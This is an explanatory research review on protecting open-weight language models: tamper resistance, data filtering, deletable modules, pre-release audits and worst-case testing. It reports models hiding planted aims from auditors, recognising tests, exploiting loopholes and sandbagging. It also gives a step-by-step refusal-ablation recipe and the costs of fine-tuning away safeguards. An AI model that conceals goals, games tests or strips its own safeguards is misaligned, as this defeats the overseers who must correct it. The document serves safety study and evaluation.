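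Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Among the defended models, TAR had the clearest effect, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, and none resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Most of the models were small, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were about as easy to tamper with in early tests. The tests covered only whether models refuse, so they do not show how well unlearning holds up.

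Defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster for this case, the harm score for one model fell from 0.56 to 0.07, although on another it fell only to 0.41. The weaker attack resembles an honest company fine-tuning on data that contain a few bad examples, so the same defence might be useful to a hospital but do almost nothing to stop a criminal.

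### Why the attacker can outlast the defence

Better engineering may not close the gap, because the provider has to finish its defence before the attacker starts. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 defences and finds that each is designed for a limited attacker. Some protect only against small changes to the weights, while others, like TAR, train the model against a short simulated attack. The attacker sees the finished weights and then decides how long to train.

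To test this, they applied six defences to four models and continued the same attack for 3,375 steps at three different learning rates. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at the start, though the smallest increase was only 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended up almost as harmful as the undefended one, scoring between 0.515 and 0.527 compared with 0.528.

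One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But the protected Zephyr was much less capable from the start, averaging 42.5% on general tests against 66.4% for the unprotected version. Each run used a single random seed, and nobody knows whether VAA would have held for longer.

Attackers may not need to train the model for long. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that defences built to resist fine-tuning can also fail against simpler forms of tampering that take less compute.

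A provider can respond by rehearsing longer attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which makes this practical by simulating one long attack and reusing the resulting change in the weights for many rounds of defence. In its developers' main tests, on a model with 1.5 billion weights, attacked models trained with PATCHER gave harmful answers 16% to 71% of the time, depending on the attack and the questions, compared with 25% to 76% for models with ordinary safety training. The largest improvement was from 56% to 18%, and the smallest was five points. An attacker can still train for longer than the attack PATCHER simulated.

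### What resistance costs an attacker

The number of steps a defence withstands matters mainly because steps cost money. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* gives a similar but higher estimate of about $200 for 10,000 steps on a model with 7 billion weights, or two cents a step. At that price, 500 steps cost $10. An attacker who had to try 40 combinations of settings, as Hossain and colleagues did, would pay $400 at 500 steps each.

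Larger models cost more per step. If the cost rises in proportion to size, 500 steps on a model with 70 billion weights would cost about $100. According to the essay, nobody has published measurements of how the number of steps needed changes with model size. The number may well fall, because larger models learn more from each example.

The essay also calculates how much tampering would have to cost today for a barrier to last. Suppose a provider wants tampering to cost more than $10,000 for the next three years. If only hardware gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year, tampering has to cost about $27,000 today. If training methods also keep improving at their recent rate, it has to cost about $700,000. The second figure is less certain because that rate describes training models from scratch, and relearning may not get cheaper as fast. Even $27,000 is more than 100 times the $200 estimate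 for the *Deep Ignorance* (2025) model, which resists tampering far longer than TAR does. Its developers filtered dangerous material out of its training data.

At these prices, computing stops few serious attackers. Data could be a greater obstacle, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much it limits attackers. This probably depends on how much the model still knows. Hossain and colleagues needed only 64 examples to remove the refusals of their 70-billion-weight model. Restoring unlearned knowledge takes somewhat more data, but Deeb and Roger's result suggests that an attacker who has some of the facts can recover most of the others. Data becomes a real obstacle only when the model never learned the subject, because the attacker then has to collect everything the model needs to learn.

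The attacker also needs skill, because training too aggressively can ruin the model. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on lost ability, the attack that made one model look most harmful also cut its score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%. A beginner might not notice that such a model complies with requests but gives useless answers. This obstacle is shrinking because AI agents can do more of the engineering than before.

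The cost of tampering may hardly matter for biological weapons. A few hundred dollars of computing, or even $10,000, is unlikely to stop someone who can pay for a laboratory and staff. A small cost is more likely to deter people whose plans are otherwise cheap, such as a teenager who wants help with malware.

### Who is still protected

The provider finishes both unlearning and tamper-resistant training before release, so neither needs anyone to watch the model in use. Both hold until someone changes the weights, though unlearning may fail before then if the operator can alter the model's internal states. Against an ordinary user, unlearning offers some protection that refusal training does not, because the model may contain less of the hazardous knowledge that a jailbreak could expose. Someone who fine-tunes the model carelessly might keep the protection or remove it without noticing. A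 determined attacker can remove it in a few hours for a modest sum.

A reasonable reply is that security rarely means making an attack impossible. Qi and colleagues compare model safeguards with safes, which testers certify for limited conditions. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Even a small obstacle will deter some people, and Qi and colleagues accept that current defences may make attacks harder in some cases.

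But a safe that takes 15 minutes to break into is useful largely because a guard or the police may arrive in that time, and nobody will interrupt an attacker who is retraining a model at home. An attacker who strips a model's defences can also publish the result, so others don't have to repeat the work as each burglar does with a safe. If removing a defence cost $10,000 and 1,000 people downloaded the stripped copy, the downloaders would pay nothing and the cost would average $10 per download.

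People already share thousands of text models with their safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Download sites can remove such models but struggle to find them reliably among so many uploads.

Shared copies of modified models may be less of a problem for unlearning than for refusals. Many people remove refusals for innocent reasons, such as annoyance at a model that declines harmless requests, and publish the result. Few people have an innocent reason to restore a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and those with a bad reason may prefer not to publish the restored model. A provider loses this advantage if its unlearning also damages the model's knowledge of ordinary biology, as TAR's did, because researchers and students then have a good reason to repair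 the model and share it.

A safety plan can therefore treat tamper resistance as a delay that ends for everyone once a capable copy without the safeguard appears, which could take only days for a popular model. A provider that wants credit for the delay should report which attacks the safeguard withstood, for how many steps, and how much ability the model lost. It should also let outsiders repeat the tests before it publishes the weights.

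## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

An attacker can easily reverse unlearning because much of the knowledge is still in the weights. A provider avoids this problem if the model never learns the material. Data filtering removes text about a dangerous subject before pretraining. A newer method lets the model learn the subject, but mostly in separate parts of the network that the provider can delete before release.

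### How data filtering works

Pretraining uses hundreds of millions of documents, and having a capable model read them all would take too much computing. Providers can instead filter in stages. *Deep Ignorance*, a study by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a filter for knowledge related to biological weapons:

1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and lists terms typical of them, about 6,000 in all.
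2. A program searches the training data for those terms. It keeps every document that contains fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the total.
3. A classifier reads the remaining 8% and estimates how likely each document is to contain hazardous knowledge. The program removes those that score above a set threshold.
4. The team trains a model from scratch on what is left, making up the missing quantity with harmless text.

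The word search takes almost no computing. The classifier then keeps harmless documents that the search flagged, such as a leaflet on flu vaccines that mentions pathogens twice. Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from all the data. The "strong" filter discarded every document that failed the word search, without using the classifier. The "weak" filter did the same until the last 50 billion tokens, where they used the classifier to restore some of those documents. Much of the evidence for their method therefore comes from a cruder filter than the full four steps.

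### How long a filtered model stays ignorant

The team tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also added a harder test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, reading and everyday reasoning.

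The team then attacked its models by fine-tuning them on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a careless operator might do, left their biology scores unchanged. Fine-tuning on the same text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's internal states on dangerous text.

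The computing needed to undo filtering is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) take 10,000 training steps as roughly the most an attacker would need to restore the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues also consider 10,000 steps a modest amount, and expect good data to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP questions and documents, a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker would not need the questions, but truly dangerous documents would be harder to assemble. Researchers do not yet know how much an attacker's success depends on the quality of the data.

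O'Brien later worried in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the paper had "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering". He now says that filtering prevents learning but is not enough when attackers hold the weights.

Anthropic's study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect. They removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because guessing scores 25% and the margin above guessing shrank by a third. They found no significant loss on harmless subjects. But the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence about models that know the subject well. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

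Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it filters training data. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of their classifiers at recognising dangerous documents written for the test. But when they added it as a second step after a cheaper classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. A provider therefore has to test the trained model as well as the filter.

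### Filtering single words, and training against the subject

Removing whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and still misses dangerous passages inside harmless documents. Even short passages can teach a model: GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filter one token at a time. They replace each flagged token with a placeholder and don't train the model to predict that position. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they filtered out medical content while trying to keep biology.

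The largest model trained with token filtering, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, the matching unfiltered model had used about a 30th of the computing. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology.

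Bringing that model back to the level of an unfiltered one took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU. Doing so after document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, far less than the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds a second defence to filtering. It filters out medical documents, then uses some of them as negative examples. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, one step of gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting medical text. Gradient ascent can damage a finished model when a provider uses it for unlearning, but spreading it through pretraining did limited harm to the model's knowledge of other subjects. The table shows results for models with about a billion weights. The last column gives the increase in error on biology questions compared with an unfiltered model, so lower is better.

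| Defence | Medical text needed to match an unfiltered model | Compared with document filtering | Added error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with negative examples | 2.09 million | 20.4 | 0.59 |

The advantage grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million weights to 20 times at a billion. Even so, two million tokens is less than 1% of the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies measure different things, though. Glarou and Jaggi count the tokens a model needs before it predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, which it can achieve partly by learning how such papers are written. WMDP tests specific facts, which probably take longer to learn. The numbers can be used to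 compare defences within one study, but not to guarantee that a model will withstand a given amount of training.

Filtering is also a weak safeguard in specialised models. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of protein sequences, with up to 3 billion weights, on data without viral proteins. Filtering made the largest model worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but not other proteins. However, the researchers could be confident of a loss for only one viral family, the retroviruses. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins, whose sequences an attacker would need to have, restored the largest model's general performance on viral sequences for $47 to $79.

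### Modules that a provider can delete

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A provider that wants to offer virology to vetted laboratories and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which provides both levels of access from a single training run.

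A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds several small blocks, or modules, to every layer, one for each dangerous subject. The combined output of these blocks is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂ · E₂(h_in) + … + m_N · E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the list of numbers that enters them, E₁ is the main block, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. What the model adjusts during training depends on the text:

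- On virology text, the main block and the virology module work together to predict the next token. Training always adjusts the module, but adjusts the rest of the model only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
- On general text, training adjusts the main model. One time in five it also switches on a module at random, so that the model learns to work with or without it.

Virology knowledge therefore collects mainly in the virology module, and the provider removes it by deleting the module. Four modules give 16 possible combinations.

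To measure how much ability remains, Roland and colleagues use a compute ratio:

compute ratio = S(ℓ) / S(ℓ₀)

Here ℓ is the reduced model's error on a subject, and ℓ₀ is the final error of an ordinary model trained on everything. S gives the number of training steps the ordinary model needed to reach a given error. Suppose the ordinary model trained for 100,000 steps. If the reduced model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary one did after 50,000 steps, its compute ratio for virology is 0.5. Ideally the ratio for a deleted subject would be 0, but even a model that has never seen virology text can predict some of it from general English and science.

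The first test used children's stories on different topics and a model with 26 million weights. For one deleted topic, GRAM's ratio was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering, which trains a model without that topic. On the remaining stories, GRAM scored 0.94 and filtering 0.96.

The main test used a model with 800 million weights and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. Roland and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the reduced models on about half a million tokens from each deleted subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. An unlearning method called MaxEnt did much worse, and its model recovered nearly to the level of the ordinary one. The attack was small, and Roland and colleagues expect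 that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

GRAM's clearest advantage appears when the provider doesn't know which documents are dangerous. In one experiment, half the training data had no labels. With filtering, the model was trained on the unlabelled text as if it were harmless, so it learned the dangerous subjects and reached a ratio of 0.85 on them. GRAM kept every module on for unlabelled text, and its model reached 0.60 after the modules were removed. A likely reason is that a module that already specialises in virology picks up most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. This matters in practice because no real filter finds everything. Still, a ratio of 0.60 means the model predicts dangerous text as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training.

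Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, the reduced versions fell further behind ordinary models on the deleted subjects, though Roland and colleagues note that the larger reduced models still did better on those subjects than the smaller ones. The larger models also resisted malicious fine-tuning better, but part of that improvement comes from the design of the test, because the attacker had the same half a million tokens at every size, which is a smaller share of the training data for a larger model.

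Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls these results preliminary. Anthropic collaborated on the research but has not used GRAM on any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even when the prompt contained the answer, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

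This limit matters offline because the attacker doesn't have to alter the weights. Connecting a downloaded model to a search engine or a folder of papers may be enough. O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2025 that the model would add little, since a person who can search for the papers can also read them. That argument gets weaker as models improve, because an agent that can read a hundred papers, reconcile them and answer a beginner's questions is much more useful than a list of search results.

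Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more useful when a model runs offline than when it is hosted. The provider of a hosted model can use classifiers to check every answer, whether it draws on documents or on what the model knows. If the provider needs a safeguard like this anyway to stop the model from misusing documents, that safeguard might also stop it from misusing its own knowledge, which would make filtering redundant. An attacker who runs the model offline can remove the classifiers and train away the refusals, but still has to find the missing knowledge.

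Honest operators can also give a filtered model the knowledge it lacks. For example, a hospital whose model knows little about dangerous infections can include the relevant treatment guidelines with each question.

### The gpt-oss result

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for its open-weight gpt-oss models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the model card, in which the company describes removing harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) then fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. Casper and colleagues cite that study as finding that OpenAI's implementation of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

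The result does not necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues suggest that whether filtering works may depend on details of the filter. They complain that model cards often omit how much data a developer removed and how much computing it used for filtering. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such matters.

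The tests also differed. Wallace and colleagues trained their model on biology tasks with access to a web browser, which could supply much of what a filter had removed. The larger gpt-oss model also has 17 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Any of these differences could explain the result. Until developers publish enough to separate their effects, a provider cannot claim that its filter works because another developer's did.

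### What larger models might work out

Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, but none of their models had more than 5 billion weights. Glarou and Jaggi found that the effect did not grow with model size when they filtered documents without adding negative examples. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a large enough model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter missed or from a handful in the prompt. Casper and colleagues say dangerous abilities could also emerge from harmless data alone, since language models can infer general knowledge from facts scattered across their training data.

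The experiments are a poor guide to this risk because most of them measured how well small models predict text or answer short questions. A model that reasons at length can combine facts in ways these tests don't capture. A question on the forum LessWrong, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, is whether removal will still help once models can re-derive whatever is missing. A provider should therefore test whether a capable model can work out the missing knowledge when given tools and time to reason, as well as whether it can recall it.

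### Facts, skills and dispositions

Filtering works best on specific facts. For example, a detail about how a particular virus spreads appears in few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them is unlikely to get it right.

Skills are harder to isolate because a model can build them from many sources. Finding a flaw in a program draws on the same understanding of code as fixing one, so a filter that removed everything useful for hacking would also remove much of what makes a model good at programming. For this reason, Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as an open problem. The GRAM experiments do not settle it. Their cybersecurity module learned from research papers, and deleting it made the model worse at predicting such papers, but this does not show that the model became worse at breaking into computers.

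Filtering is poorly suited to removing dispositions, such as a readiness to insult people or to comply with harmful requests, because they require no precise knowledge and ordinary text is full of examples. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on data without toxic or harmful content were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than unfiltered models. One explanation suggested in those studies is that a model may need to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked variants of one of the filtered models and found that it did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

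Rathi and Radford also trained their models to decline questions about medicine, the subject they had filtered out. The model trained with token removal declined these about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally, because it only had to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. The model trained with document filtering learned the task badly and also refused many harmless questions.

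For dispositions, adding material may work better than removing it, as Tice and colleagues found with their documents about well-behaved AI.

### Releasing a reduced model and hosting the full one

Filtering expert knowledge of biological weapons out of a model's training data does not require anyone to watch or control the model in use. Ordinary users who download the model and ask it questions cannot get this knowledge from it, to the extent that the filter worked. The same seems true of careless fine-tuners, at least if their data are unrelated to the subject. But a laboratory that trains a copy on its virology papers could restore some of the knowledge unintentionally, and a determined attacker can restore it on purpose or give the model documents that contain it.

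Filtering is still the best-supported way to limit misuse of an offline model. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences, but advise against relying on it alone.

A provider can keep the lost knowledge available to people with a legitimate need by publishing the reduced model and hosting the full one. Vetted researchers use the full model behind identity checks, filters and logs, while everyone else can download the version without the dangerous subjects. With GRAM, the provider would delete the modules before publication. With filtering, it could further train a private copy on the removed material. Rathi and Radford expect this further training to be reasonably efficient for a developer but expensive for an attacker.

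This arrangement depends on keeping the full model secret. In GRAM's main experiment, each module had about 49 million weights, a small fraction of the model, and was built to fit the main block that the provider would publish. Anyone who obtained a module could probably add it back to a downloaded copy of that block, so a provider would have to guard the modules as closely as the full model.

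## Audits and tests before release

A provider that publishes weights cannot correct every copy afterwards, so it has to find out before release whether its training and filtering worked. Alignment audits look for aims or habits that nobody meant to give the model. Capability tests, preferably run with the model's safeguards removed, measure how much it could help someone who wants to do harm. Neither needs anyone to watch the model in use.

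### Interpretability before release and during use

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal states to find out what information they hold or what the model is doing. Whether it requires watching the model in use depends on when people apply it. A probe that screens requests for misuse has to run for as long as the model does, so it works offline only if the operator keeps it on. An auditor can apply similar techniques once, to fixed weights, without monitoring the model afterward.

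A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal states into features, many of which match a recognisable idea. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's internal states. Either might help an auditor find an aim that never appears in the model's answers.

Anyone who has the weights can use these tools, so open release brings in more auditors, as Tse and colleagues point out. But outside auditors usually get the weights at the same time as everyone else, when the provider can no longer take them back. If a provider wants outside audits to influence its decision about whether to release the model, it has to give auditors access before release.

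### A blind test of auditing methods

To measure how well audits work, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country.

Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned theirs from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way. Many models admitted their behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. The team therefore collected prompts that drew out confessions and trained the models to answer them without confessing. For some models, the team also penalised the original confessions, and these models hid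 their behaviour best.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The team told it that each model had a planted behaviour but not which one. It questioned the model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools. The table shows some of the results.

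| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal states towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Choosing how the model's answers begin, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's side of the conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
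| Having the model continue plain text outside any conversation, with a helper model | 58.0% |

Two of the three best tools get the model to write outside its usual role as an assistant, where it may reveal what it has learned to hide. The third sets how the model's answers begin, which keeps it in that role but can start it on an answer it would otherwise avoid. The helper model writes many varied starting points and runs them all. Without the helper, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat. A provider that hosts a model can stop customers from prompting it in these ways, but an operator who has the weights can always do so.

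The interpretability tools helped less. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had only the simpler training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that turned up useful evidence on their own often failed to help the agent. The agent sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise for evidence, or drew no conclusion from the evidence it had. A better auditor might therefore get more out of the same tools.

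The 58% figure overstates the method's performance in some ways. The auditor knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment could not measure how often the auditor would wrongly report one in a normal model. The figure is also an average of very different results. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but the tool helped little with models that had learned it from conversations. A hidden aim that arose by accident in training might not resemble either kind of planted behaviour.

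In other ways the figure is too low, since a provider could use a stronger auditor and run it for much longer. Varying the audit would help more than repeating it. With chat alone, the auditor found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 and the deference in 41.

A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has one, and an audit that catches 58% of hidden aims finds nothing. Even if the audit never raises false alarms, the chance falls only to about 4.5%.

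Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists two related results from 2026. In January, the company found that its audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company openly, although a model that hides its sabotage would presumably be harder to catch. In April, it introduced introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. They worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways, so they might help an operator who downloads a modified model from a stranger.

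### What an audit certifies

An audit certifies one exact set of weights, and only under the conditions the auditor tested. In AuditBench, for example, invented documents described a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and during the audits each model had a standing instruction saying it was PRISM-4. An auditor who left out that instruction might have missed the behaviour. A real model might similarly misbehave only in a certain language, with a certain tool or in response to a hidden trigger.

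By the four-step test, an audit remains valid until someone changes the weights. An ordinary user can rely on it after using a checksum to confirm that the downloaded file is the one the auditor examined. A careless fine-tuner creates a new model that nobody has audited. An audit for hidden aims offers no protection against a determined attacker, who can train new aims into the model.

An audit no longer applies after a model is fine-tuned, because fine-tuning can weaken its refusals and values even when the data are harmless. Nor does it apply to a merged model, even if both original models passed, since nobody tested the combined weights. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which pruning, which deletes some of the weights, and quantisation, which stores them less precisely, also made models less safe. Many people download quantised versions because the full model doesn't fit on their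 machines, so even someone who never trains a model may be running weights that no auditor examined.

New tools change the conditions a model was tested under, even though its weights stay the same. OpenAI has repeatedly found that access to a web browser substantially raises its models' scores on tests of dangerous biology, according to Wallace and colleagues. An audit of a chatbot is also a poor guide to how the same model will act once it can send emails or change patient records.

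A provider can at least tell operators when to test again. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release changes materially. A position paper, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), warns that a model's safety properties do not automatically carry over to models derived from it. It proposes expanding the model card, the document released with a model, so that developers state whether they repeated their safety tests after later training, how the results compared with the base model's, and how little extra training is enough to weaken the model's safety.

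Retesting a model after fine-tuning is difficult. The agent in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) examines the training data and the model before and after training, then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score. In over 1,400 audits, covering eight kinds of attack and five harmless models, it caught 56.2% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless jobs. Basic content filters on the training data could not detect these attacks. But the agent had trouble detecting subtle damage from fine-tuning that wasn't an attack, the kind of damage a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records most needs to know about.

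### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit is less reliable, whether the model later runs on the provider's servers or offline. Tse and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A provider that hosts the model can compare the audit with its logs and correct a mistake, but one that publishes the weights may never learn that the audit was wrong.

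Auditors are trying to make their tests more realistic. In January 2026 Anthropic updated Petri to make it harder for models to notice they were being tested. In March the company studied a measure of how easily audit transcripts can be told apart from real use, and examined whether giving the auditor resources from real deployments helped. Honest offline operators have an advantage because they can copy their own real settings. A hospital, for example, could run the model on past tasks in a sealed copy of its system, with the files and tools the model would normally see.

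A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. Training it directly on the task probably makes this harder, because the training rewards it for doing well. This is another reason to modify a model before judging how dangerous it is.

### Why ordinary tests give only a lower bound

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has at least that ability, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack it. It may have refused, misunderstood the prompt or needed a tool. For example, Wallace and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b long questions about every stage of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, partly to remove the refusals, it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%.

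Ordinary tests give a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and simulated tampering gives a higher lower bound. Tse and colleagues say that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound, but this is too strong, because a real attacker may find a better method than the tester did.

Testers with full access to a model can fine-tune it, edit its weights directly or alter its internal states while it runs. They can do none of this through prompts alone, so Tse and colleagues consider full access a requirement for testing open-weight models. Evidence from AuditBench suggests that full access currently helps more in testing what a model can do than in searching for hidden aims.

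Such tests can be useful for hosted models too, because thieves might steal the weights. The talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* also raises the question of whether tampering can reveal weaknesses to undiscovered jailbreaks.

### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software that estimates it as

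gap = a₁ · c₁ − a₀ · c₀

where a is the model's accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge close to weapons knowledge, and c is the share of harmful requests that it answers. The subscript 0 marks the released model and 1 the model without safeguards.

To measure c, they wrote 1,111 harmful questions on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks with the help of a language model, and had another model judge whether each answer complied. To measure a, they took whichever of the four options the tested model gave the highest probability, which yields an answer even from a model that would refuse. They would have preferred to ask realistic dangerous questions and compare the answers with experts' answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous.

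The software can remove safeguards by fine-tuning, for example on 51 harmful requests with full answers. It can also use refusal ablation, which needs no training:

1. Run the model on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and average its internal states for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. The result, r, is a direction in the internal states associated with refusing.
3. Repeat this at each layer, and keep the direction whose removal reduces refusals most without changing how the model answers harmless prompts.
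4. Replace every block of weights, W, that writes to the internal states with W − (r rᵀ / ‖r‖²) W.

The last step subtracts the component of each block's output along r, so the model can no longer produce the signal that leads it to refuse. This takes less computation than fine-tuning, and in the reported tests it degraded the model's ordinary answers less.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights and found that the gap widens as models grow. Based on the formula, this may be because removing refusals exposes more knowledge in a larger model, even if the refusals are equally easy to remove. Suppose two models answer 5% of harmful requests as released and 95% without safeguards. If the smaller one gets 40% of the WMDP questions right, its gap is 0.36. If the larger one gets 75% right, its gap is about 0.68.

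The estimate is better for comparing models than for judging how dangerous any one of them is. A model that guessed at random would get 25% of the WMDP questions right, which in this example would give it a gap of about 0.23. The formula also assumes that a model that does well on harmless multiple-choice questions can give accurate instructions for something harmful.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate the gap before they train a model, while they can still change the model's size or spend more on safety. In the formula, refusal training mainly lowers c₀, which leaves a large gap for an attacker to exploit. Filtering lowers a₀ and a₁ together, so less ability remains after an attacker removes the refusals.

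### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In a worst-case test, the provider attacks its own model and measures what the attacked version can do. OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, suitable data and over a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but not build such a model from scratch. They then retrained the model as that attacker might, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

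The researchers first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained separate versions for biology and for cyberattacks.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss, with access to a web browser, on public and in-house question sets. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published laboratory procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them, because early tests had shown that it was furthest behind experts at this task.

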